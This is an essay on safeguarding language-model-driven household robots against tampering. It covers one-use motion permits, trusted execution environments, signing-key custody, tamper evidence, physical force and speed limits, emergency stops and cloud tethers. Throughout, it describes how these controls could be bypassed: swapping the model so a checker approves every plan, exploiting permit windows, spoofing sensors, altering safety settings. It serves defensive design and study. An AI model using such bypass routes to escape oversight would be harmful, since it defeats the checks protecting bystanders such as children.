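The closest published design may be one for an excavator. Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, wanted to stop a digger that takes instructions through a language model from dumping its load somewhere the operator hadn't approved. Their system issues a one-use permit for each movement. Slightly simplified, it is:

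permit = MAC_K(n, hash of action, hash of movement, hash of starting state, hash of mission rules, ρ, expiry time)

K is the secret key, n is a number the system uses only once, and ρ is how far the joints are allowed to drift after approval, about 6 degrees in the tests. Just before the movement starts, the gate checks the permit again, confirms that the operator hasn't withdrawn permission, measures the joints, and marks the permit as used. Changing the movement changes its hash, so an attacker can't substitute a different movement under the same permit.

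The second check, made when the movement starts, matters a lot. One version of the system checked everything at approval, but at the start it checked only that the permit was authentic, unexpired and unused. In 552 simulated attack cases, that version let through 120 unauthorised movements. The full system let through none, and it accepted all 120 harmless cases. A version that required exactly the same joint positions also stopped every attack, but it rejected 24 of the harmless cases because the machine had drifted by 4 millimetres.

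These results come from the designers' own simulations, and the gate is software. Heydari Shahna and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't reach the actuators directly, though a determined owner could. Their work shows how to write a permit that nobody can reuse or alter, but someone would still have to move the gate into the motor drive.

Other projects are developing related checks. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) sends an action to the low-level controller only if one gate confirms that the action belongs to a signed mission and another finds it safe. RLSOK, an open-source project presented in the forum post *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, is meant to make robots check, just before each command, that their software is still approved. Its developer has so far reported results only on mock hardware, and the program runs on an ordinary computer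 that the owner can administer.

### One command through the whole design

Suppose that someone built a household robot with all of these parts, and its owner asked for the boiling water.

1. The planner, which can be any open model the owner likes, proposes the usual route past the child.
2. The checker, running in the trusted execution environment, compares the plan with its signed rules and the camera's view of the room. It rejects the route and substitutes a detour round the far side of the table.
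3. The motion controller turns the detour into wheel and arm movements. Trusted software confirms that these movements match the approved plan and issues a permit that lasts a few seconds.
4. The motor drive verifies the permit, confirms that it is new and that the joints are where they should be, and supplies current.
5. The checker keeps watching. If the child gets up and runs towards the robot, it withdraws the permit and the drive switches to a safe stop.

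The third step is harder than it sounds, because some trusted program has to establish that the angles and speeds sent to a drive match a sentence such as "Carry the pot round the table". The excavator design uses a trusted generator that produces the movement directly from the approved action. A robot running π₀.₅, which produces no written plan, has nothing equivalent.

| Part | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
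|---|---|---|
| Fused key | The chip accepts only the chosen signer's software | The private key stays secret and nobody replaces the chip |
| Secure boot | The checker and rules are genuine at start-up | The chain of signatures includes the rules |
| Version counter | Nobody can reinstall an old, faulty checker | The signer raises the number after each important fix |
| Measured boot | Any changed component leaves a different record | The code that takes the first measurement is genuine |
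| Trusted execution environment | The administrator can't alter the running checker | Its own code has no serious bugs and nobody attacks the chip physically |
| Remote attestation | Another party learns what the robot started | That party knows the approved values and acts on the answer |
| Authorising motor drive | No current without a valid permit | The owner keeps this drive, and the checker approved the right movement |

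Many of these assumptions are reasonable when the attacker is an intruder on the network, but much less so when the attacker is the owner. Habeeb and Chen exclude attackers with physical access to the chip, and so does *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (Hasan and Mohan, 2023), a study of checks on motor commands. An owner has physical access every day, and locks on other devices have a mixed record against people with such access.

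The checker also depends on its sensors. Liu and colleagues, who treated the owner as a possible attacker, acknowledged that someone could plug a fake GPS receiver into their prototype and get it to sign a false position. They suggested building the receiver into the chip. A kitchen robot would need something similar for its cameras, though even a genuine camera is useless if someone covers it.

### What builders have measured

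How much a lock slows the robot depends heavily on how often the robot has to consult the protected part of the chip. *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019) described an early design that put checks on actuator commands in TrustZone. Hasan and Mohan later found that checking every command could take too long. Their small rover had 200 milliseconds to send four motor commands, but checking all four brought the whole task to 261 milliseconds. They therefore checked only a random selection, two of the four on the rover, so that an attacker couldn't know which commands would get through unchecked.

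Random checks may deter an attacker who fears detection. They are less suitable in the kitchen, where a single unchecked command could tip the pot. The excavator's approach seems better suited to a plan checker, since one permit covers a whole movement. The excavator's gate took a median of 0.50 milliseconds per case and less than 2.58 milliseconds in 95% of cases. In a checker like RoboGuard, the language model would probably cause far more delay than the lock.

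Habeeb and Chen avoided repeated switching by keeping the drone's route planner inside the trusted environment and giving it sole control of the serial connection to the flight controller. Linux still provided the network and file storage. The researchers killed the planner's helper program in Linux, used up the computer's resources, and crashed Linux. The drone avoided the obstacle each time. Moving data through files or the network was at most 3% slower than in an ordinary program, although one test of communication between programs took 2.8 times as long.

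| System | What the researchers tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and Mohan's selective checks | TrustZone checks on a rover's motor commands | 261 ms for all four commands, against a limit of 200 ms |
| Liu and colleagues' AliDrone | Signed GPS positions, with a car standing in for the drone | About 1.5% of processor capacity and 0.3% of memory |
| Habeeb and Chen's Ringmaster | Route planning in a protected environment on a real drone | 0–3% lower data throughput |
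| Heydari Shahna and colleagues' permits | One-use permits for a simulated excavator | 0.50 ms median per case |

AliDrone's overhead is so low partly because it needs few measurements. Suppose the drone signs its position at times t₁ and t₂ and can't fly faster than v. Any point it visited in between, at distances d₁ and d₂ from the two positions, must satisfy d₁ + d₂ ≤ v(t₂ − t₁). These points fill an ellipse, and if the ellipse doesn't touch a no-fly zone, the drone can't have entered the zone. The drone can therefore wait longer between signatures when it is far from any zone. On a drive away from an airport, 14 signed positions were enough, whereas signing once per second would have produced 649.

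The 1.5% figure, however, is for a 1,024-bit signing key, which is shorter than current practice accepts. With a 2,048-bit key, the small computer couldn't sign positions at the GPS receiver's full rate. AliDrone also only proves where a drone has been and doesn't stop it from going there.

Cheap hardware is another obstacle. The FOSDEM talk *Keeping safety-critical programs alive when Linux isn’t able to* says that trusted execution environments are now available "on even low-end commodity devices". Lu, Xi and colleagues (2025) found in *FC-TEE* that low-cost drones often lack the necessary security hardware. Both can be true, because a drone's flight controller may use a much simpler chip than its companion computer. Even Habeeb and Chen's Raspberry Pi 4 lacked a memory-protection feature, so they had to use another method. Lu and colleagues isolated the important flight tasks mostly in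 software, which added an average of 2.7% to execution time. This helps against software attacks, but without a fused key an owner may still be able to install different flight software.

### How much code to trust

Every program in the protected part of the chip can contain bugs, so builders try to keep that part small. Longari and colleagues decided against moving a whole controller into it, because a larger protected part would be harder to verify and would need more updates, and each update could give attackers an opening. They moved only the inputs and settings, a test of whether the output is physically plausible, and the response to a failed test. Habeeb and Chen's protected operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million in Linux.

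This advice is hard to apply to a plan checker. RoboGuard's last step, which compares a plan with logical formulas, is an ordinary program and could be quite small, but a language model writes the formulas. If the model stays outside the protected part, the owner can replace it with one that writes no formulas, and the program will then approve every plan. Moving the model inside would protect it, but its behaviour would be almost impossible to verify line by line, and it would need far more memory and computing power than most protected environments have.

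As a compromise, the manufacturer could turn the rules into formulas at the factory and sign the formulas. The robot would then not need a language model to interpret a rule such as "never carry boiling water within a metre of a person". It would still have to recognise the water and the person, which probably requires another neural network. It would also lose RoboGuard's ability to adapt general rules to a particular room. *AuthGuard-R* recommends a small, deterministic gate that experts can review and perhaps isolate in hardware. Such a gate is much better suited to checking who signed a mission than to judging whether a child is too close to a pot of boiling water.

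### When permission runs out mid-step

For a robot arm bolted to a bench, cutting the power is often a reasonable response to a missing permit. A humanoid that loses power falls over, and if it is carrying boiling water, the lock may cause the injury it was supposed to prevent. *From bits to atoms* recommends stop functions that work even when someone has compromised the main controller, and adds that the right way to stop depends on the robot.

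The excavator tests show how much the stopping method matters. When permission ended while the loaded arm was swinging, freezing the commanded position pushed the swing motor to 102% of its normal torque limit, and the arm took up to 6.3 seconds to settle. A planned stop used no more than 74% of the limit, and the arm settled within 2.1 seconds. Neither method spilled soil in the forbidden area if permission ended before the dumping phase. If permission ended during dumping, the planned stop spilled slightly more there, up to 0.33 cubic metres compared with up to 0.24 for freezing. With no supervision after the start, up to 1.23 cubic metres fell there.

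The simulation also paused the excavator while the computer worked out how to stop, but a real robot that is falling would keep falling during that calculation. A legged machine would need a stop that is ready at every moment, such as lowering itself into a crouch or putting the pot on the nearest surface. The software that keeps it upright would have to keep running after the permit expired.

Drones have a similar problem because they fall when their motors stop. In Habeeb and Chen's design, the flight controller handles balance and the protected planner decides where to go, so losing Linux doesn't bring the drone down. A humanoid could have the same division, with balance always authorised and tasks requiring a permit. But a robot needs fast, strong leg movements to catch itself after a stumble, and a drive that always allows those movements also allows a kick. To tell the two apart, the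 designer would have to put the balance controller in the trusted part as well, which would make that part larger.

### Who holds the signing key

The maker is the obvious choice to hold the key because it knows the hardware, writes the updates and can fix a flaw in every robot it has sold. But the same key would let it reserve ordinary functions for expensive models, as Unitree did with the Go1. If the company closed or lost interest, nobody could sign a repair, and a stolen key could expose every robot that relies on it.

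A regulator would have less reason to charge extra for functions, and could insist on the same rules for every brand. But it would have to approve urgent fixes quickly and protect a key that would be very valuable to attackers. Under AliDrone, the regulator has less to do. The chip holds a private key that even the owner can't read, and an auditor, such as an aviation authority, has only the public key needed to check signed positions. The auditor can catch a false report but can't send software to anyone's drone.

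If the owner holds the key, as many PCs already allow, secure boot protects the robot against intruders and faulty updates but lets the owner change anything. It doesn't protect the child from the owner, who can sign a version of the software without the rule about hot liquids.

Several parties could share control of the checker through a threshold signature, which is valid only if enough of them sign. *AuthGuard-R* uses this method to let supervisors approve riskier missions. If each release needed signatures from any two of the maker, the regulator and the owner, none of them could remove the check alone, and the owner and the regulator could still repair a robot whose maker had gone out of business. The arrangement would fail if the maker signed whatever its customers wanted.

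The owner could be free to add household rules, such as keeping the robot out of the nursery, because an added rule can never make the checker more permissive. Removing a basic rule would require a joint signature. Adding rules wouldn't help an owner who wants fewer refusals, but the signed rules could let that owner adjust some settings within fixed limits, such as how far the robot stays from a child.

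### Locks that the owner may open

Some phones and laptops take a middle course by being tamper-evident, which means the owner can change the software but can't easily hide the change. On many Android phones, the owner can turn off the check on the operating system's signature. The phone first erases the owner's data, to protect it from a thief, and then shows a warning each time it starts. It also reports its unlocked state through attestation, so a banking app can refuse to run. Chromebooks have a developer mode with a similar warning, and some Samsung phones blow a fuse when they first run unofficial software, which permanently disables certain functions.

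A robot could do the same. The owner would unlock the checker, perhaps by holding down a button inside the case, and the motor drive would turn on an amber light and add an entry to a permanent log. *SoK* recommends tamper evidence for humanoids, among other protections. After an injury, investigators could use the log to see whether the checker was running at the time. Whether owners or makers should have to keep such a log is a legal question.

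This design is much easier to defend than a lock nobody can open. An owner whose robot refused a request about a pot would no longer have to either accept the refusal or break into their own robot. People would also have less reason to look for a way past the lock, which matters because intruders could use any method they found.

The comparison with phones is imperfect because a phone's warning mostly reaches the person whose data is at risk, while a robot's amber light would have to warn a visitor who may not know what it means, or a child too young to read. The owner could also cover the light with tape. The drive could instead limit an unlocked robot to slow, weak movements, which would protect the child even if nobody noticed the light.

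## The case for force, speed and power limits built into the body

A lock on the plan checker works only if every part of it is secure, from the signing key to the motor drive. The alternative is to build an arm that is too weak and too slow to injure anyone badly. It then matters much less what software the arm runs or who last edited it. Safety engineers call this inherently safe design, and they generally prefer it to guards and warnings, which people can remove or ignore.

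Limits in the body also cover more cases than a lock does. They still protect people when an owner deletes a rule, a hobbyist never installs a checker, an intruder gets onto the network, or the model misjudges the scene. A visitor can test the arm's force limit by pulling against it with a luggage scale, which is much easier than verifying a signed report about its software.

### Which limits are hardest to change

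Only some force and speed limits are built into the body. The table lists limits from easiest to hardest to change. The order is approximate, because a badly protected safety controller may be easier to alter than a well-protected setting.

| Limit | What it takes to change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software parameter | Editing a number | Other programs on the same computer may be able to edit it too |
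| Password-protected safety setting | The password, or a flaw in the software that asks for it | The owner often has the password |
| Separate safety controller | Its programming tool, or different wiring | It enforces whatever settings someone gave it |
| Drive firmware | New software for the motor electronics | Some drives accept unsigned updates |
| Fuse or fixed current limit | Opening the case and replacing a part | A fuse can react too slowly to soften a blow |
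| Gearing | Taking the joint apart | A gear that reduces speed increases force |
| Motor size | A new motor, often with new mounts and electronics | A small motor also does less useful work |
| Mass of the moving parts | Building a different arm | The owner can put something heavy in the gripper |

LeRobot's optional cap on joint movements is a software parameter. A safety controller is a separate, simpler computer that monitors the robot and stops the motors if a joint moves too fast or pushes too hard. The AI model can't change the controller if the designer has isolated it from the computer that runs the model, but the owner may be able to.

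The biggest difference is between limits that depend on stored code or numbers and limits that depend on mechanical parts. Once one owner works out how to change a setting, thousands of others can download the change, as happened with the Go1. Changing a gearbox takes tools, a spare part and an afternoon for each robot.

Padding is hard to place in this order because software can't remove it, but an owner can cut it off with scissors. Owners have little reason to do so, though, because padding doesn't make the robot refuse requests and may let it work faster. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports collision tests with two collaborative arms, which are designed to work near people without a cage. Passive padding raised the permissible speed from 0.25 to 0.35 metres per second at one test position, and from under 0.2 to 0.3 at another.

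### The 2017 studies

Two studies published in 2017 showed that a safety setting gives little protection once someone controls the software around it. Researchers at the security firm IOActive examined collaborative arms from Universal Robots and Rethink Robotics, along with consumer robots from other companies. Drives & Controls reports that the researchers could remotely change the safety settings of Universal Robots' arms and make the arms move arbitrarily. According to Engadget (2017), IOActive also warned that these arms could fracture a skull even at low speed. The settings limited how much of their strength the arms used, so changing the settings made the rest available.

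Universal Robots told Fortune (2017) that it monitored potential vulnerabilities and that its products went through rigorous safety certification. Rethink heard about the problems in its robots in January and appeared to have fixed the major ones in February.

In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017) used software vulnerabilities in a conventional industrial robot to undermine three things it should guarantee: accurate sensing, correct execution of its control logic, and the safety of its operators.

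Standards have since partly caught up. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main robot safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adds cybersecurity requirements. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists them among the main changes to Part 1, which covers the robot itself. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), which covers installation, has a clause on cybersecurity and another on setting the parameters of safety functions. Better security does less to stop an owner who has the password than it does to stop an intruder, so people who favour limits built into the body want them in the table's lower rows.

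### How hard the hand can push

Suppose that a robot's shoulder motor produces 0.1 newton-metres of torque for each ampere of current, that a fixed circuit limits the current to 20 amperes, and that a gear multiplies the torque by nine. The most the shoulder can produce is:

0.1 N·m/A × 20 A × 9 = 18 N·m

Ignoring friction and the weight of the arm, a hand half a metre from the shoulder can push with 18 ÷ 0.5 = 36 newtons, roughly the weight of 3.7 kilograms. No program can make this motor push harder while the circuit and the gear stay in place.

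*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the force limits for different parts of the body from ISO's specification for collaborative robots. The lowest is 65 newtons, for the face. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has a separate class for small, weak robots. Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives its thresholds as 10 kilograms, 50 newtons and 250 millimetres per second. An arm that pushes with 36 newtons is well within the 50-newton force threshold.

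But the force is that low only at the hand. Ten centimetres from the shoulder, the same torque produces 180 newtons, more than the 140 the specification allows for a trapped hand or finger. A child with fingers in the crook of the arm could be in more danger than one standing in front of the gripper.

### How fast the arm may move

An arm that can push with only 36 newtons can still hit much harder, because a moving arm carries energy. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), usually called ISO/TS 15066, gives a way to convert a force limit into a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain the derivation in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

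The model treats the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the person as a mass m_H at rest, and the soft tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. The spring is most compressed at the instant when both masses move at the same speed. By then it has absorbed ½μv² of the robot's energy, where μ combines the two masses:

μ = (m_R × m_H) ÷ (m_R + m_H)

A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

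v = F ÷ √(μk)

For the chest, the specification sets a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, a body mass of 40 kilograms and a force limit of 140 newtons, or 280 newtons if contact lasts less than half a second. If the robot's mass is 10 kilograms, the reduced mass μ is 8 kilograms and the permitted speed for such a brief contact is 280 ÷ √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres per second. If the robot's mass is 35 kilograms, the permitted speed is about 0.41 metres per second.

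These speeds are correct for effective masses of 10 and 35 kilograms. The specification calculates an arm's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of whatever it is carrying. An arm with 10 kilograms of moving parts and an empty gripper therefore has an effective mass of 5 kilograms and may move at up to 0.84 metres per second. With 35 kilograms of moving parts, the limit is 0.51 metres per second. Halving the mass makes sense for an arm fixed at one end, but it probably understates the effective mass of a humanoid that walks into someone, because its whole body is moving at walking speed. For a 35-kilogram humanoid, the better estimate is therefore 0.41 metres per second, about a third of normal human walking pace.

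The answer also depends on where the robot hits and whether the person can move away.

| Contact | Force limit | Effective mass 10 kg | Effective mass 35 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, person free to move back | 280 N | 0.63 m/s | 0.41 m/s |
| Chest, person pinned against something | 140 N | 0.28 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Face, person free to move back | 65 N | 0.14 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

The pinned case uses Zanella and colleagues' stricter method, which treats the person as immovable. They argue that the specification may underestimate the danger of being pinned because its formula assumes the person can recoil. The face figures are only for comparison, since the specification doesn't permit contact with the head that carries any energy, according to *Safe physical HRI* (2019). That paper also applies a pressure limit, which lowers the chest force limit from 280 to 240 newtons if the robot touches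 only one square centimetre. The two chest speeds then fall to 0.54 and 0.35.

All these numbers are doubtful for a child on a kitchen floor. The force limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz that measured when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. Entering a child's weight into the formula would raise the permitted speed, since a lighter body moves away more easily, but it would be wrong to conclude that the higher speed is safe without force and stiffness values for children. Even the adult values are provisional. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute that has worked on replacements, points out that nobody had verified them by experiment.

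### Why weakness alone isn't enough

Suppose the arm with the 36-newton push has an effective mass of 5 kilograms. A steady push of 36 newtons brings it to 1 metre per second within about 7 centimetres. If it then hits an adult's chest, the peak force in the model is v√(μk), or about 333 newtons. That is above the limit and more than nine times the motor's maximum steady push.

The designer therefore has to limit speed as well, and a gear ratio of nine does little to help. On a 24-volt supply, this motor could in principle move the hand at 13 metres per second. A much smaller motor with the same torque per ampere, a limit of 0.9 amperes and a gear ratio of 200 would give the arm the same 36-newton push but a top speed of 0.6 metres per second. Its electrical power would be about 22 watts instead of 480. However, the higher gear ratio makes the joint hard to push back by hand, which is a problem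 for anyone trapped behind it.

Engineers can also use control software to make an arm behave as if it were lighter. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi programmed simulated arms to yield on contact, which reduced the arms' effective mass and let them move faster under the same rules. But an owner who replaces that software restores the arm's original effective mass.

Limits built into the body also make a robot much slower, because the designer has to set them for the worst case. Zanella and colleagues calculated this for a Franka Panda, a research arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kilograms. Without information about where people are, the arm has to move at about 0.10 metres per second in case it traps somebody's face. It could move more than ten times faster if it had reliable information that it would touch only an arm or a torso and that nobody could get trapped.

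At 0.10 metres per second, the robot takes half a minute to carry the pot three metres from the stove to the table. Many families could accept that. They would find it harder to accept the same speed for emptying a dishwasher, and the owner who was already tired of refusals would soon lose patience.

### What the standards cover

ISO's standards for industrial robots are much more developed than those for robots at home.

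| Document | What it covers | Status | Covers home robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their installation | New editions published in 2025 | No |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Contact with collaborative industrial robots | Published in 2016, due for revision since June 2025 | No |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and professional use | 2014 edition current; replacement awaiting approval in June 2026 | Yes |
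| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that have to balance actively | Committee draft under consultation in June 2026 | No |

Zanella and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2 now includes the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066, unchanged, as Annex M. They also report that the standard now calls only a particular application collaborative, not the robot itself, because people had come to assume that collaborative arms were safe by design whatever they were doing. This change is a problem for anyone who wants to put all the safety into the robot's body.

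ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which sets out the scope of Part 1, excludes consumer products. ISO/TS 15066 doesn't apply outside industry either, though ISO considers its principles useful there. A robot in a kitchen therefore comes under ISO 13482. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the new edition of that standard as taking account of physical contact between people and robots. The final draft entered the approval stage in July 2025, according to ISO, and was still there almost a year later.

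The gap is wider for humanoids. The proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by the British standards body BSI, said that no existing standard dealt with industrial robots that have to balance. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the draft to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and explicitly excludes household robots, among others. The technology journalist John Koetsier expects humanoids to leave their safety cages within 18 months, but in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (2026), he says the standards for that are nowhere near ready.

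All these standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. Even if a maker follows ISO/TS 15066 for a home robot, a hobbyist building one from parts can ignore it.

### Knives and boiling water

Force limits assume that the robot touches people with something blunt. The 36-newton hand is harmless when it presses with a flat palm, but if it holds a knife whose tip touches one square millimetre of skin, the pressure is 36 newtons per square millimetre, 15 times the limit for the chest in *Safe physical HRI*. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asked whether a "wimpy" robot that handles a knife is acceptable. According to Fraunhofer IFF (2019), the specification doesn't allow any sharp contacts under force limiting.

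In a 2017 video, IOActive showed a hacked robot stabbing a tomato with a screwdriver. The video was partly a joke, but Fortune reports that the researchers could imagine a similar attack on a toddler or a pet. A maker could fit a gripper that can't hold a knife, but that gripper would probably also struggle to hold harmless tools such as a wooden spoon.

Boiling water is a harder case. Two litres of water in a one-kilogram pot weigh about 29 newtons, so the 36-newton hand can carry them if a spring or counterweight supports the arm. An arm too weak for the pot could still carry a mug of tea, which is enough to scald a small child. No arm that is useful in a kitchen is weak enough to be safe with hot liquids. A low speed helps, because a slow robot spills less and gives a parent time to pick up the child. But whether the robot should carry the pot past the child at all depends on what the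 pot contains, which a fuse or gear can't detect.

### Tasks that need force

Some of the best reasons to want a robot at home involve lifting, and a robot that lifts people can't have weak arms. Helping a 70-kilogram person out of bed can take up to about 700 newtons, far more than any of the specification's limits for a single contact.

It could still have little power. Power is force multiplied by speed, so with suitable gearing, and if losses are ignored, the 22-watt motor could lift 700 newtons at about 3 centimetres per second. Such a machine couldn't strike anyone hard, but it could slowly crush someone trapped against a wall, so it would need some other protection, such as a release that the trapped person can reach. Zanella and colleagues add that current standards pay little attention to sustained contact, where the danger comes from prolonged or repeated strain rather than a collision.

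A humanoid's legs also have to be strong enough to hurt someone, even if its maker gives it weak arms. A 35-kilogram humanoid has to push against the floor with about 343 newtons just to stand up, which is more than the 280 newtons allowed in a brief contact with an adult's chest. It needs more force to climb stairs or recover from a stumble.

### Emergency stops and robots that fall

An emergency stop is unusual among robot safeguards because a bystander can operate it. The best versions don't depend on the robot's main software. A function called safe torque off uses a circuit in the motor drive to block the current that produces torque, whatever commands the computer is sending. If the stop button connects directly to that circuit, the AI model can't override it. Unplugging a small tabletop arm has much the same effect.

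Engineers distinguish three ways of stopping a machine. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on after the halt. An arm that loses torque while holding the pot will sag and spill it, unless springs close its brakes when the power fails. A controlled stop largely avoids this, but the controller must keep working for another second or so.

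A humanoid needs a controlled stop even more than a robot arm does, because it falls over without power. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company developed one for Digit, its warehouse humanoid. By its third generation, Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell over when communication with it failed, which created a new danger. The company later put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before cutting the power. Every Digit in the field still works behind barriers when its movement or stability could endanger people. For the next generation, Agility plans to use onboard computers to detect people and keep the robot at a safe distance from them, which again depends on software.

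A fall involves far more energy than the contact limits allow. If the centre of mass of a 35-kilogram humanoid drops 60 centimetres, the fall releases about 206 joules. The chest calculation allows the tissue to absorb F²/2k, or about 1.6 joules. Most of the energy in a real fall would go into the floor and the robot, but if 1% of it went into one part of a child's body, it would exceed the adult limit.

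Researchers working on safer falls have mostly tried to protect the robot. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes falls by a humanoid called PM01 after it slipped, tripped or lost power. With soft protectors, the pressure over most of the contact area stayed below 10 megapascals. That is still about four times the chest limit in *Safe physical HRI*, although a floor is much harder than a person and the two figures aren't directly comparable. *SafeFall* (2025) instead trains the robot to fall better. Over more than 5,000 falling scenarios, the training reduced the peak contact force by 68.3% compared with a robot that kept trying to walk.

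The padding would work after a power cut and under any software, so it counts as a limit built into the body. The trained fall needs powered motors and a program that the owner can delete. The robot also extends an arm to absorb the energy, which makes sense on an empty floor but could hit a child sitting there. The most reliable way to make a falling robot less dangerous is to build it small and light, or to give it wheels and a base wide enough to keep it upright without power.

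### Weakness as a selling point

Makers of collaborative arms already advertise some of these qualities. Zanella and colleagues describe such arms as typically having light links and rounded edges. Factories have a clear reason to pay for this, because an arm that can safely touch people may not need a cage.

The Californian company Satyress goes much further with ThreeHalves, a four-legged rescue robot with a humanoid upper body, horns and optional chainsaws. The Newsweek story *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) reports that the company's website explains how to stop the robot. It has fail-safe brakes and pin locks, and piercing its shared air reservoirs stops it. Satyress also advertises that the robot has trouble getting through ordinary doorways, can't turn round in some narrow hallways, and can be fitted with larger horns to keep it out of buildings.

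It isn't clear how serious ThreeHalves is. Some people online suspect it is an art project, and Satyress isn't developing it as an autonomous robot. But its limits are built into its body, so they still apply if an owner changes the software. A robot too wide for a door can't get through it, whatever program it runs, and a bystander can see that it won't fit. Piercing the air reservoir is less reassuring, because someone has to get close enough to do it while the robot is holding a chainsaw.

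## The case for tying the robot to the maker's servers

A maker that wants to stop the owner from tampering with the plan checker could run it on the maker's own servers. The owner then couldn't delete the rule about hot liquids, rewrite it or go back to an old version, because the owner wouldn't have the files.

A robot has a cloud tether if it needs the maker's servers for some or all of its functions. A tether can improve the safety check as well as protect it. The judge model in *HazardArena* would strain a home computer, but a data centre could run it for thousands of robots. The maker could also correct a bad rule for every robot at once, and might notice that a robot has given one household the same refusal forty times.

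An owner who can't edit the check may still be able to stop the robot from using it. How much this weakens the case depends on which functions the robot loses without the maker's servers.

### Four degrees of tether

| What depends on the servers | What the owner can do offline | If the connection drops while the robot is carrying the pot |
|---|---|---|
| The planner, and the checker with it | Very little, apart from manual control if the maker provides it | The robot finishes the current step and has no next one |
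| Only the checker | Everything or nothing new, depending on how the robot treats a missing answer | The robot continues with the approved plan, but the server can't check it again if the child moves |
| A permission that the robot has to renew | Everything, until the permission expires | Nothing changes unless the permission expires before the pot reaches the table |
| Updates and a remote off switch | Everything, indefinitely | Nothing changes |

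Running the planner in the cloud gives the owner a strong reason to keep the robot connected, and it lets the server check each plan before sending it. The robot still needs a small local program that can safely put down whatever it is holding, such as a pot, when the connection fails.

If only the checker is in the cloud, the robot can plan without it, and the maker has to decide what the robot should do when the checker doesn't answer. A robot that goes ahead anyway has no check whenever it is offline, while one that refuses can't make dinner when the router breaks. Even then, the refusal binds the owner only if some part of the robot that the owner can't change, such as the authorising motor drive in the locked design, requires an answer.

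Delay also limits what a remote server can check. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels a metre while it waits two seconds for an answer. The server can approve the route before the robot sets off, but an onboard system has to react if a child suddenly runs in front of it.

A robot with a renewable permission regularly proves which software it is running, through remote attestation, and receives a new permission with an expiry time. If the permission lasts 24 hours and the robot renews it every hour, an internet outage shorter than 23 hours won't stop the robot, but an owner who removes the check just after a renewal could use the robot without it for up to 24 hours. A ten-minute permission would reduce that time to at most ten minutes, but any longer outage would stop the robot. Either way, the robot needs a clock that the owner can't alter, and it shouldn't start a task that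 it can't finish before the permission expires.

The loosest form of tethering works only if the owner wants to connect the robot occasionally. In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain describes early iPhone updates that found and erased users' modifications. A robot maker could similarly restore a deleted plan checker with an update, but not on a robot that never went online again.

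### The rifle mount

In January 2025, OpenAI cut off an engineer who had connected its model to a rifle. The engineer, known online as STS 3D, had used the company's Realtime API, which gives other people's programs access to its models, to control the rifle's motorised mount by voice. In his video, he announces an attack from the front left and front right, and the rifle aims and fires at the nearby walls.

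Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* that OpenAI told Futurism it had found the violation itself and told the developer to stop before the magazine asked about it. The policy OpenAI cited forbids customers to use its services for weapons, or "to automate certain systems that can affect personal safety".

When OpenAI shut down the engineer's access, he lost the voice interface but kept the gun mount. Kowatek's *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry gun gets shut down by OpenAI* traces the project to a motorised swivel chair the previous August. By November the mount could already turn to any angle and fire, although the videos show only blanks and simulated lasers. The article compares the model's contribution to an overwrought voice-activated remote control. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* points out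 that plenty of open-source models could do the same job. Neither Futurism nor Gizmodo reports whether he switched to one.

OpenAI's servers didn't stop the rifle from firing in the video. The engineer couldn't edit the model, but it still passed on his commands. OpenAI later acted against his account. Gizmodo writes that the company had seen the video, but OpenAI's statement doesn't explain how it found the project, so it's hard to know whether it would have caught someone who posted nothing.

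Cutting him off was still worth doing. It took OpenAI very little effort, nobody had to visit the machine, and a less capable builder might have given up. But it is weak evidence that tying a robot to its maker's servers protects against a determined owner, because the dangerous part of the machine never depended on the server.

### When the servers close

A robot tied to its maker's servers stops working if it loses its internet connection. Letting the robot run for a day on each permission from the server is a decent solution for short outages. The maker going bankrupt is a much harder problem, and one bankrupt maker has already left families with robots that had lost their servers.

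Embodied made Moxie, a robot meant to help children with social and emotional skills. Moxie talked using a large language model that needed a constant connection to the cloud, according to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*. When the company announced it was closing because of "financial challenges", parents posted videos of their families saying goodbye to the robot. The servers shut down on 30 January 2025.

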